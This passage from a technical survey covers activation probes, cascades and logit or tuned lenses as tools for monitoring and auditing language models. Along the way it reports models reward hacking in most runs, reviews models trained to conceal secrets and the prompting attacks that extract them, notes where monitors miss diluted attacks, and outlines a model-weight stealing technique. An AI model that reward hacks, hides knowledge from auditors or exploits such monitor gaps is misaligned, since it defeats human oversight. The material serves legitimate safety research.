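(Every design here also adds a constant b, left out of the formulas.) The other designs first pass each activation through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that learns its weights along with the rest of the probe:

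yⱼ = A₁ · ReLU(A₂ · hⱼ)

A₁ and A₂ are matrices of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets a probe draw boundaries that no linear probe can. For example, no straight line separates the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of a square from (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the score ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) − ½ for a point (u, v) is negative at the first two corners and positive at the others. The Gemini probes used two layers of 100 units. On a model of width 8,192, the first layer alone would have 819,200 weights, 100 times as many as a linear probe.

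Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

attention = Σ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

The learned vector v gives each token a score, and the learned vector q determines how much that score counts. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their outputs.

MultiMax drops the averaging and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head k:

MultiMax = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ · yⱼ)

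The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

rolling = maxₜ [ Σ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ) ], with both sums over j = t − 9, …, t

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had earlier used a simpler version with plain averages over 40 tokens.

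### Why averaging loses a short passage

Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens 4 and ordinary tokens −1, and flags any prompt whose mean score is above zero. A 100-token attack with 60 harmful tokens has a mean of (60 × 4 − 40) / 100 = 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 60 tokens appear in one block within a 100,000-token prompt, the mean is (240 − 99,940) / 100,000 = −0.997, and the probe misses the attack. A harmless prompt of that length scores −1. Lowering the threshold to −0.998 would catch the attack, but it would also flag harmless prompts whose mean was only slightly above −1.

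Attention pooling helps, but only up to a point. If q · y is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. The four rules then give these scores:

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.997 |
| Attention | 3.98 | −0.59 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 |

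In the long prompt, the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones because there are so many more of them. The probe would flag the prompt only if q · y were just over 6 for harmful tokens, and a million-token prompt would require 8.3. Training on short prompts does little to push q · y that high, because a value of 5 already produces a nearly perfect score on them.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but lets a single stray token cause a false positive. If one ordinary token in 50,000 scores 4 by accident, a harmless prompt has a 0.2% chance of containing one at 100 tokens and an 86% chance at 100,000. Rolling means reduce this problem because they average the stray score with its neighbors. A 4 averaged with nine scores of −1 gives −0.5, which is below the threshold, unless the stray token also gets a large attention weight.

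### Trained on short prompts, tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the researchers also used different kinds of prompts in each. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while the ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. The ordinary validation prompts were unrelated to coding, and the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, which is easier to confuse with hacking.

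For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting weights, or seeds, and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used validation data to set its threshold. Long prompts appeared only in the test set, so they influenced neither choice. The harmless long prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

To compare designs on one number, they took a weighted average of error rates. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions, and 5 for missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic count most because real attacks are very rare. The main results were:

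| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

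The results match the worked example. Both kinds of averaging over the whole prompt missed most long attacks. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised many false alarms, and a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Rolling means gave most of the benefit of the maximum with far fewer false alarms.

The published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 12.3% for the linear probe, 7.3% for the attention probe, 4.2% for the selected probe, 3.9% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 3.1% for prompted Flash. These five rank in the same order with either weight, but the probes fall further behind Flash with a weight of 5. Every classifier missed some attacks, and on the hardest test set prompted Flash missed 21% and the selected probe 42%.

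Choosing the best of 100 seeds lowered test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst pooling designs was more than ten times as large. When the researchers resampled their seeds, the selected probe beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but they could not distinguish its performance from that of the other leading designs. One of these came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with a test error of 2.53%. AlphaEvolve's feedback included some long prompts, which gave its probe an advantage over designs developed only on short ones.

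Training the attention probe on long prompts almost eliminated its long-context failures, which shows that the design can represent the right weights given suitable training data. It cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory and had to be moved in and out. The selected probe came within 0.26 percentage points of this result without that expense. The cheaper route is clearly better for a team that tries many designs, but a team that has settled on one and expects long inputs might reasonably choose to train on long prompts.

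### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe's score contains more information than its verdict. Very high and very low scores are usually right, and most errors lie in between. A cascade uses this by setting two thresholds:

- below t₀, accept the prompt;
- above t₁, flag it;
- between them, ask a language model to read the prompt and decide.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which uses more compute. To find good pairs of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues started with a cascade that sent every prompt to the language model. They then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, always taking the step that added the least error per language model call avoided. Some steps reduced the error because the probe correctly classified prompts that the language model misclassified.

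When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower estimated error than either the probe or Flash alone. If a call to the language model uses one unit of compute and the probe uses a ten-thousandth of that, a million prompts use 1,000,000 units with the language model alone and 80,100 with the cascade. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving in compute, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers picked the best operating points from a plot of test results.

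McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model a fixed share of inputs, those whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two scores. Adding a fine-tuned model of one billion parameters improved on the probe even though that model did worse than the probe by itself, so the two must have made different mistakes. But adding a model of the same size that they had only prompted, not fine-tuned, made the combined scores much worse than the probe's own.

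The first stage of Anthropic's cascade, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs only one threshold. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The first stage never blocks an exchange by itself, so a high false-alarm rate is acceptable there. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed less than a fortieth of the computation of running a language-model classifier on every exchange.

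A user with read-only access can build any of these cascades. The second stage reads text, which the user already has, and can be any available language model.

### Why one layer fits on disk

The selected probe needs a vector for every position because it scores each token before finding the highest-scoring window. A user who has saved only the average activation of each prompt can fit a mean-pooled linear probe, but cannot recover the individual positions that attention or rolling means would use. The average also cannot replace the token activations in an MLP probe, since the MLP's output for an average generally differs from the average of its outputs.

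Storing activations at every position is still manageable for one layer. If the 3,175 training prompts had 500 tokens each, their activations at a width of 8,192 would take 26 GB for one layer and 2.1 TB for eighty. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads one layer. They contrast this with the advice of Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes read many layers and who rerun the language model during training. Saved activations are especially useful for comparing designs, since probes with a hundred different seeds and every pooling rule can be trained on the same files without rerunning the model. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for their whole project, for less than $10 a month.

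Long prompts make storage a problem even for one layer. The Gemini test set had 2,530 long prompts. If each had a million tokens and the model's width were 8,192, the activations from one layer would fill about 41 TB. The researchers split this evaluation across many machines, each of which loaded part of the data.

Even a finished attention probe can process each activation as it arrives and then discard it. Each head keeps a running average A and a running total Z of the weights. When a new token arrives with weight e^s and value v, the probe adds e^s to Z and then updates the average:

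A ← A + (e^s / Z)(v − A)

A rolling-mean probe also has to remember the last ten weights and values, and the highest window so far.

### Judging whether a request is high-stakes

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those where it gives medical or investment advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 short examples that GPT-4o had written and labelled. They then tested the probes on six datasets of quite different material, including medical notes and conversations that involved tools.

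Their attention probe, which had one head and no MLP, reached an average AUC of 0.916. It did slightly better than the mean, and about as well as a version that weights each token by its own score. The last token did consistently worse, and in most cases so did the maximum and the maximum of rolling means. This is nearly the reverse of the Gemini result, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, whereas a single passage can make a prompt an attack. On one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may be enough to determine the label, the maximum did nearly as well as the better methods.

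When the threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes inputs, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes inputs and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The researchers concluded that a probe would work better as a first filter than as the only monitor. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it substantially. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human labels on a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o's. The probe also responded to single words. It flagged a harmless story about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

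### Reading every token at every layer

Some probes read every layer instead of one chosen layer. The probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pool the tokens within each layer, then pool the resulting layer vectors. The paper tests three ways to do both steps on Llama 3.2 3B: simple pooling, a learned weight for each token and layer, and full self-attention, in which every token's vector can draw on every other's. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are positive) and recall.

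| Pooling method | Trained weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

ToxicChat and WildGuardMix are collections of harmful and harmless prompts. More flexible pooling improved results in every column, most of all on data from other sources. But all three methods read every layer, so the table does not show how much the extra layers contributed. The learned weights give some indirect evidence that the extra layers helped, because on toxic prompts the weights were spread over layers 17 to 28 instead of concentrated on one.

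Reading every layer requires a much larger grid of activations. In a model with 28 layers and a width of 3,072, the activations for a 512-token prompt, including the starting vectors, take up 91 MB, against about 3 MB for one layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro ran into memory limits on longer inputs. Their smallest dataset had 7,000 examples, and they do not establish how few would be enough.

### A signal for reward hacking

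A model reward hacks when it scores well on a test or in training without doing the intended task, for example by copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of their runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Goodfire looked for an internal sign of it by computing a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. Passages of internet text that scored high along the resulting direction included one about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and one about a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the original code examples, which is good evidence that the direction responds to something more general than a coding pattern. The evidence for the title's claim that models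 "know" is weaker, because a direction that responds to descriptions of cheating may also respond when a model merely mentions cheating.

Goodfire reports that probes for this signal caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. The simplest linear method was therefore enough to find a useful direction for reward hacking. But an agent's run can be very long, so a monitor still needs a pooling rule that does not dilute a brief episode of cheating.

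### When a nonlinear probe earns its extra data

With few labels, simple pooling is usually safer. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe did best on small training sets, and that attention overtook it only with more data. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. An attention model has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them. If too little data leaves its query vector pointing in the wrong direction, its error can be higher than a linear classifier's.

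Rare positives cause a similar problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes trained on unbalanced labels consistently did worse than mean-pooled linear probes. Weighting the classes equally narrowed the gap but did not close it on long replies.

Changing the pooling rule of a linear probe requires no extra labels and sometimes improves performance more than adding parameters does. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared rules on 20 kinds of compliance problem, in texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952, against 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The research group EleutherAI found that whether the mean or the last token worked better depended on the collection of datasets. Its attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean,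 but they had no clear advantage over the last token on the collection where the last token did well.

How much attention probes help depends on the type of label too. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets with activations from Gemma 2 9B. Attention probes beat logistic regression, a linear probe, by about 0.03 in median AUC, but the gain varied by task. On everyday moral judgements, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. On recognising political news, both scored 0.98, because the linear probe already separated the classes well enough to leave little room for improvement.

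Monitors that must locate harm within a long session need the most data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent probe, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token, on Reflection AI's model Beam. A language-model judge had split the sessions into more than a million chunks and labelled each as harmful or harmless. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe did about as well as an MLP that scored each token separately. With more chunks, it located the harm better than the MLP did, and it was still improving at a million.

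With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful test chunks, and the language model Kimi K3, which read the text, detected 72.7%. The same judge labelled the training and test data, which favoured the probe. On isolated requests, the language models did better when few false alarms were allowed.

These results suggest that someone with read-only access should start by saving every position at one layer and using a linear probe to compare the mean, the last token and rolling means. An MLP or attention probe is worth fitting once there are thousands of varied labelled examples and the best linear probe still makes errors that better pooling does not fix. If the monitor will face long inputs, some of the test prompts must be long, even when all the training prompts are short. The mean-pooled Gemini probe missed 14% of short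 attacks but 99% of long ones, a failure that testing on short attacks alone would not have revealed.

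## The logit lens: reading intermediate layers as words

Unlike a probe, which can only detect what its maker thought to label, the logit lens needs no labels or training. It needs only a single activation from partway through the model. It treats that activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens that the model would then predict.

### Scoring the vocabulary from a middle layer

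The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a vector h from any layer:

x = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

score of token v = u_v · x

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, g holds the learned constants of the final normalisation, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and u_v is the row of the unembedding matrix for token v. The user ranks the tokens by score, or applies softmax to get probabilities. The result at the last layer is the model's actual prediction, while the result at an earlier layer is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

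Suppose a model has width 2 and a vocabulary of three words, "gold", "silver" and "sorry". Their unembedding rows are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and g is (1, 2). Someone asks the model for its secret word, and after a middle layer the last position holds h = (7, 1). The root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so h / RMS(h) = (1.4, 0.2) and x = (1.4, 0.4). The later layers add (−6, 6), which makes the final vector (1, 7) and x = (0.2, 2.8).

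| Token | Middle-layer score | Probability | Final score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 2.8 | 70.5% | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| silver | 1.8 | 26.0% | 3.0 | 0.5% |
| sorry | −0.2 | 3.5% | 8.2 | 99.4% |

The model replies "sorry", and someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the secret. The lens shows "gold" at the middle layer.

### The first readings of GPT-2

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, who applied it to the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The input text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then converged on the model's final prediction, often well before the last layer. For example, after "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct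 "oregressive".

The lens showed some predictions only in the last few layers. One was "plasma", which GPT-2 correctly predicted when a sentence repeated an earlier phrase ending in that word. Until those layers, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens did not display.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, in which case the lens would produce gibberish. This is less likely in ordinary transformers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to stay the same. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

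### Recovering the missing weights

Besides activations, the lens needs the constants g and the unembedding matrix from the model's weights. For an open-weight model on a remote server, the user can download just these. If the owner withholds them but the interface returns full logits, the user can estimate both together.

Computing the root mean square takes no weights, and the constants can move into the matrix. Write m_v for g ⊙ u_v. For a final-layer vector h at position i, let xᵢ = h / RMS(h). Then the logit of token v at that position is

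zᵢ(v) = m_v · xᵢ

The user knows zᵢ(v) and xᵢ, so this is a linear equation in the d entries of m_v. Using d positions with linearly independent vectors gives d equations, which have exactly one solution. In the example above, the final state (0.2, 1.4) gave "gold" a score of 0.4. Suppose another position has the final state (1, 1) and gives "gold" a score of 2. Solving 0.2a + 1.4b = 0.4 and a + b = 2 gives (a, b) = (2, 0), which is the correct row.

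The user can reuse the same positions for every token in the vocabulary. At a width of 8,192, the user needs at least 8,192 positions, or 17 prompts of 500 tokens if the interface returns logits throughout the prompt. Positions from the same prompt count separately, unlike examples for a probe, because each one gives a new equation and there is no label to generalise. For 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logits take up 2.1 GB and the activations 134 MB, at two bytes per number. Because the server rounds its numbers, the user should collect several times the minimum number of positions and solve by least squares.

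(Models that also subtract the mean when they normalise add a constant per token to the unknowns. Gemma 2 passes its final scores through a fixed curve, which the user has to invert first.)

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried the harder task of recovering the unembedding matrix without any activations. A logit vector has one entry per vocabulary token, but all of a model's logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, where d is the width of its activations. By collecting more than d logit vectors, the researchers could work out d and recover the unembedding matrix multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. They did this for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The recovered matrix would be useless for the logit lens because its coordinates differ from those of the activations, but access to final-layer activations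 removes this ambiguity.

One of their tests also shows a limit of the regression. The final states of GPT-2 Small have 768 entries but effectively span only 757 dimensions. The regression can't recover how the unembedding matrix treats the other 11 dimensions, however many prompts it uses, and a vector from a middle layer might have a component in them.

Many interfaces return log-probabilities instead of logits. At each position, these equal the logits minus an unknown number that is the same for every token. Subtracting a fixed reference token's log-probability from each token's removes that number, and the regression then gives each token's row minus the reference token's row. These differences are enough for the lens because using them shifts every score at a position by the same amount, which leaves the ranking and the probabilities unchanged.

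Returning only the five most likely tokens causes more trouble, because each position then supplies at most four differences. Recovering the full matrix would take at least 262 million positions instead of 8,192. Suitable positions would also be difficult to choose, because "gold" enters the top five only where the text makes it likely. The states at those positions probably resemble each other, which leaves many of the equations nearly redundant.

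Carlini and colleagues got around this limit with logit bias, an option that adds a chosen constant to a token's score before softmax. They raised four tokens at a time into the top five and measured how far each one's score was from a reference. OpenAI and Google have since made the attack harder. Where the option exists, recovering every row still takes a very large number of queries, but an auditor with 100 candidate words needs only 100 rows. Recovering those takes 25 queries at each of 8,192 positions, or about 205,000 in total.

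### Models trained to keep a secret

A model that hides something it knows is a natural test for the lens, because the output is no guide to what the activations contain. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while refusing to state it:

- a word-game model, based on Gemma 2 9B, that gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it;
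- a gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, that answers as though it knows the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing;
- an encoded-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits, but will not reveal what it says.

The secret word never appeared in the word-game model's training data, so the model had to infer it from hints.

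A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one prompt, the reply, and the top tokens from a single layer, then guessed the secret. For the word-game model, the team read layer 32 of 42 at the two tokens that open the assistant's turn and gave the auditor 100 tokens. For the gender model, they read layer 23 at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's prompt and gave it 200. For the encoded instruction, they read layer 50 of 80 at each token of the code.

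They also tried a variant of the lens that skips the final normalisation and unembedding, and instead ranks tokens by the cosine similarity between the activation and each token's starting vector. The table gives the auditor's success rate for the word and the gender. For the instruction, another language model scored five guesses from 0 to 100 on their similarity to the truth, and the table gives the highest score.

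| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt and reply | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, with lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| The same, with similar tokens | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Direct question and reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, with lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| The same, with similar tokens | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
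| The same, with the best prompting attack | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

On ordinary prompts, which for the word-game model were requests for a hint, the lens doubled the auditor's success. In one readout from the "gold" model, the top token was "gold", and the top hundred included its translations into several languages and several apologies. The readout came from a position before the reply, so the word was already active when the model began to write. In a control that supports this interpretation, tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, lowered the auditor's success to 19.4%.

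When the question asked for the secret word directly, the lens almost never revealed it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without retrieving the word, in which case the activations at that point contain little to read. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a later tool, a language model trained to describe activations, identified the word 21% of the time.

Prompting worked far better on the other two secrets. In the strongest attack, the researchers wrote the start of the user's next message, such as "Yes, my gender is:", and let the model complete it. Writing the start of the assistant's reply worked nearly as well. Neither attack requires access to activations, so both are worth trying before the lens if the interface accepts partly written turns.

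### How far the result carries over

The researchers chose the layers for the two Gemma-based models by seeing which worked, which an auditor who does not know the secret cannot do. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also relies on knowing the secret. It sorts activations from 21 word-game models into regions, reads each region as a list of tokens, and chooses which region to display by looking for the secret. For 17 of the models, the displayed region had the secret among its top four tokens. Ranking regions by how often the model's activations fell in them did not reliably find the right one.

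How a model acquired its secret also affects how easy the secret is to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word-game and gender models without unrelated conversations, which biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that the lens looked unrealistically good on the word game. They then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools, including the lens, and found that readability depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even among models that showed the trained behaviour equally. Models that learned the behaviour during their original post-training, instead of in a separate step afterwards, were fairly often harder to read. The 84% is therefore a poor guide to how well the lens would read a secret that arose by accident.

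### Lens readings as inputs to a classifier

The lens's output can also be used as input to a classifier. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. They used features such as how uncertain the lens distribution was at each layer and how highly it ranked the token the model eventually produced. For Llama 2 13B, a classifier using these features was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for one that used the hidden state directly and 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome.

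On Gemma 2 9B, a classifier using the hidden state scored 78.5%, slightly better than the 77.4% for one using lens features. The comparison favoured the lens, because its features covered every layer while the hidden-state classifier read only one layer, at the first token of the answer. Using the lens to supply features for a classifier also gives up one of its main advantages, since the classifier needs thousands of labelled answers.

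### Layers that use other coordinates

If a layer stores information in different coordinates from the last layer, the lens can assign a high probability to the wrong word. In the three-word example, rotating the middle vector (7, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 7). This loses no information, because a later layer could undo the rotation. But the lens now scores "gold" at −0.4, "silver" at 2.6 and "sorry" at 8.6, which gives "sorry" a probability of 99.7%.

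The logit lens soon showed similar problems on real models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens often failed to produce plausible predictions on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three families of open models from 2021 and 2022. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token, in more than half the layers.

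"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measured the logit lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the average of the model's final predictions. For a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The bias arises partly because the coordinates drift from layer to layer. A map fitted separately for each layer can correct much of this, but it requires some training.

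Huginn, an experimental model that runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly, shows how much a reading depends on the decoder. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it arithmetic problems and decoded its hidden states in two ways. After the fourth block, the logit lens produced words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse". When they ran the same state through the model's closing layers before decoding it, the top tokens were the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first block, the logit lens produced digits and the closing layers produced words like "answer". A user with read-only access cannot run those closing layers on a chosen state, so they would have taken the fourth block's state for noise.

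### Concepts of several tokens

The lens gives one score to each vocabulary token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Readers can sometimes recognise the concept from a fragment, such as "oregressive" when they can see "aut" before it. A name that begins with a common fragment is harder to recognise, because many other words begin the same way.

Cywiński and colleagues used encoded instructions several words long, such as "demonstrate pure outrage". As the model read the code, each English word appeared near the token that completed its encoding, so no single position held the whole phrase. Words from the prompt and reply appeared in between. The auditor had to discard the irrelevant tokens at each position, guess a word from the rest, and assemble the words into an instruction.

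Comparing activations with the tokens' starting vectors worked much better here than the lens, and on ordinary prompts the lens tokens lowered the auditor's score. A likely reason is that the lens favours tokens the model may write next, while a starting vector represents a token the model has just read. The variant also has weaknesses. For example, it often ranked female words above male ones on the model that believed the user was a man.

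### Vectors that steer the model but cannot be decoded

An activation can also affect a model's behavior without corresponding to any word. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which represent tasks such as naming a country's capital. To make one, Nadaf averaged last-position activations over 15 inputs with worked examples of the task and subtracted the average over 15 inputs without them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

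The study covered 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if the steered model answered more than 10% of questions correctly. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer in unsteered runs, it ranked the answer's token in the top ten for more than 10% of questions. Both succeeded in 58 cases, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The widest gap on capitals was for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

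The two tests differ in ways that probably exaggerate the gap. A steered output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it, usually within five tokens, while the lens was scored on one particular next token. The lens did best on capitals at layer 32, the model's last, where its ranking is the model's own prediction. So the expected token was rarely among the unsteered model's ten most likely next tokens. The model's answer may have started with another word or used a different token for the name. In steered runs, the lens still reached only 7.8% on capitals. If that figure includes the last layer, many of the correct answers must have come after the first token or in another form.

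Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from unsteered activations, with a copy trained on shuffled labels as a control. In five of the ten cases, the network predicted the answers better than the control could explain. For example, when the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had to give a word's first letter, the lens scored 8.1%, the network 91.2% and the control 34.6%. The activations in these five cases contained the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. In the other five, the control could account for the network's results.

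The clearest evidence comes from applying the lens to the function vectors themselves. Even when vectors steered a model to the right answer more than 90% of the time, the lens decoded them into fragments such as "aber" and "oman". Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of these vectors' top 50 tokens matched any correct answer. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction to carry out a computation rather than its result.

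A blank readout is therefore weak evidence that a model contains no hidden information. It shows only that the activation does not point clearly towards any token's row in the unembedding matrix. The information may be stored in another form or place, as it may be when a probe finds nothing. The model may also not have retrieved it yet, or may have learned a behavior that no single word describes. If the lens produces a suspicious word, an auditor can check whether the original model also produces it on the same prompt, but there is no comparable check for a blank readout.

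## Lenses with a fitted map: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens fails when a middle layer stores information in different coordinates from the last layer. One remedy is to convert the activation into the last layer's coordinates before decoding it:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

Here U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation with its learned constants, A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector of d entries. Each layer has its own A and b. If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Researchers choose A and b in several ways, and the choice affects both the access they need and what the decoded words mean.

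### Training the map on the model's own predictions

Belrose and colleagues choose A and b so that the lens's probabilities at a middle layer match the model's final prediction at the same position. They call the result a tuned lens. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

KL = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) is the model's final probability for token v, q(v) is the lens's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Nobody has to label anything, because the model's output serves as the target.

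As with a linear probe, this training uses gradients, but not gradients of the language model. Write x for A h + b, and N for the matrix of derivatives of the normalisation step at x. With p and q as vectors that have one entry per token,

gradient for b = Nᵀ Uᵀ (q − p)

gradient for A = [ Nᵀ Uᵀ (q − p) ] hᵀ

In these formulas, the activation h and the target p are fixed numbers that the user can read from the model. Everything else belongs to the lens or the readout, so the user doesn't need to know how the model's later layers would respond to a change in h. Someone with read-only access can therefore fit a tuned lens, given the unembedding matrix or a good estimate of it.

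Belrose and colleagues trained each map for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or 65.5 million tokens in all. At a width of 8,192, the activations for that much text take up 1.07 TB for one layer and 86 TB for 80 layers. The user does not have to store all of this, but the server has to send it unless it can run the training itself.

In 2023 tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a prediction made the actual next token. Lenses trained on a base model transferred well to fine-tuned versions of it. On general text from the chat model Vicuna 13B's evaluation, a lens trained on the underlying LLaMA 13B increased the divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

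### A least-squares map from paired activations

Linear regression can find a map without any training steps. The user reads the activation hᵢ at a middle layer and the final-layer vector yᵢ at the same position, for many positions, and chooses W and b to minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − (W hᵢ + b)‖²

Din and colleagues proposed a linear shortcut of this kind at about the same time as the tuned lens. The solution, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, also use to analyse a later lens, is

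W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

b = mean(y) − W · mean(h)

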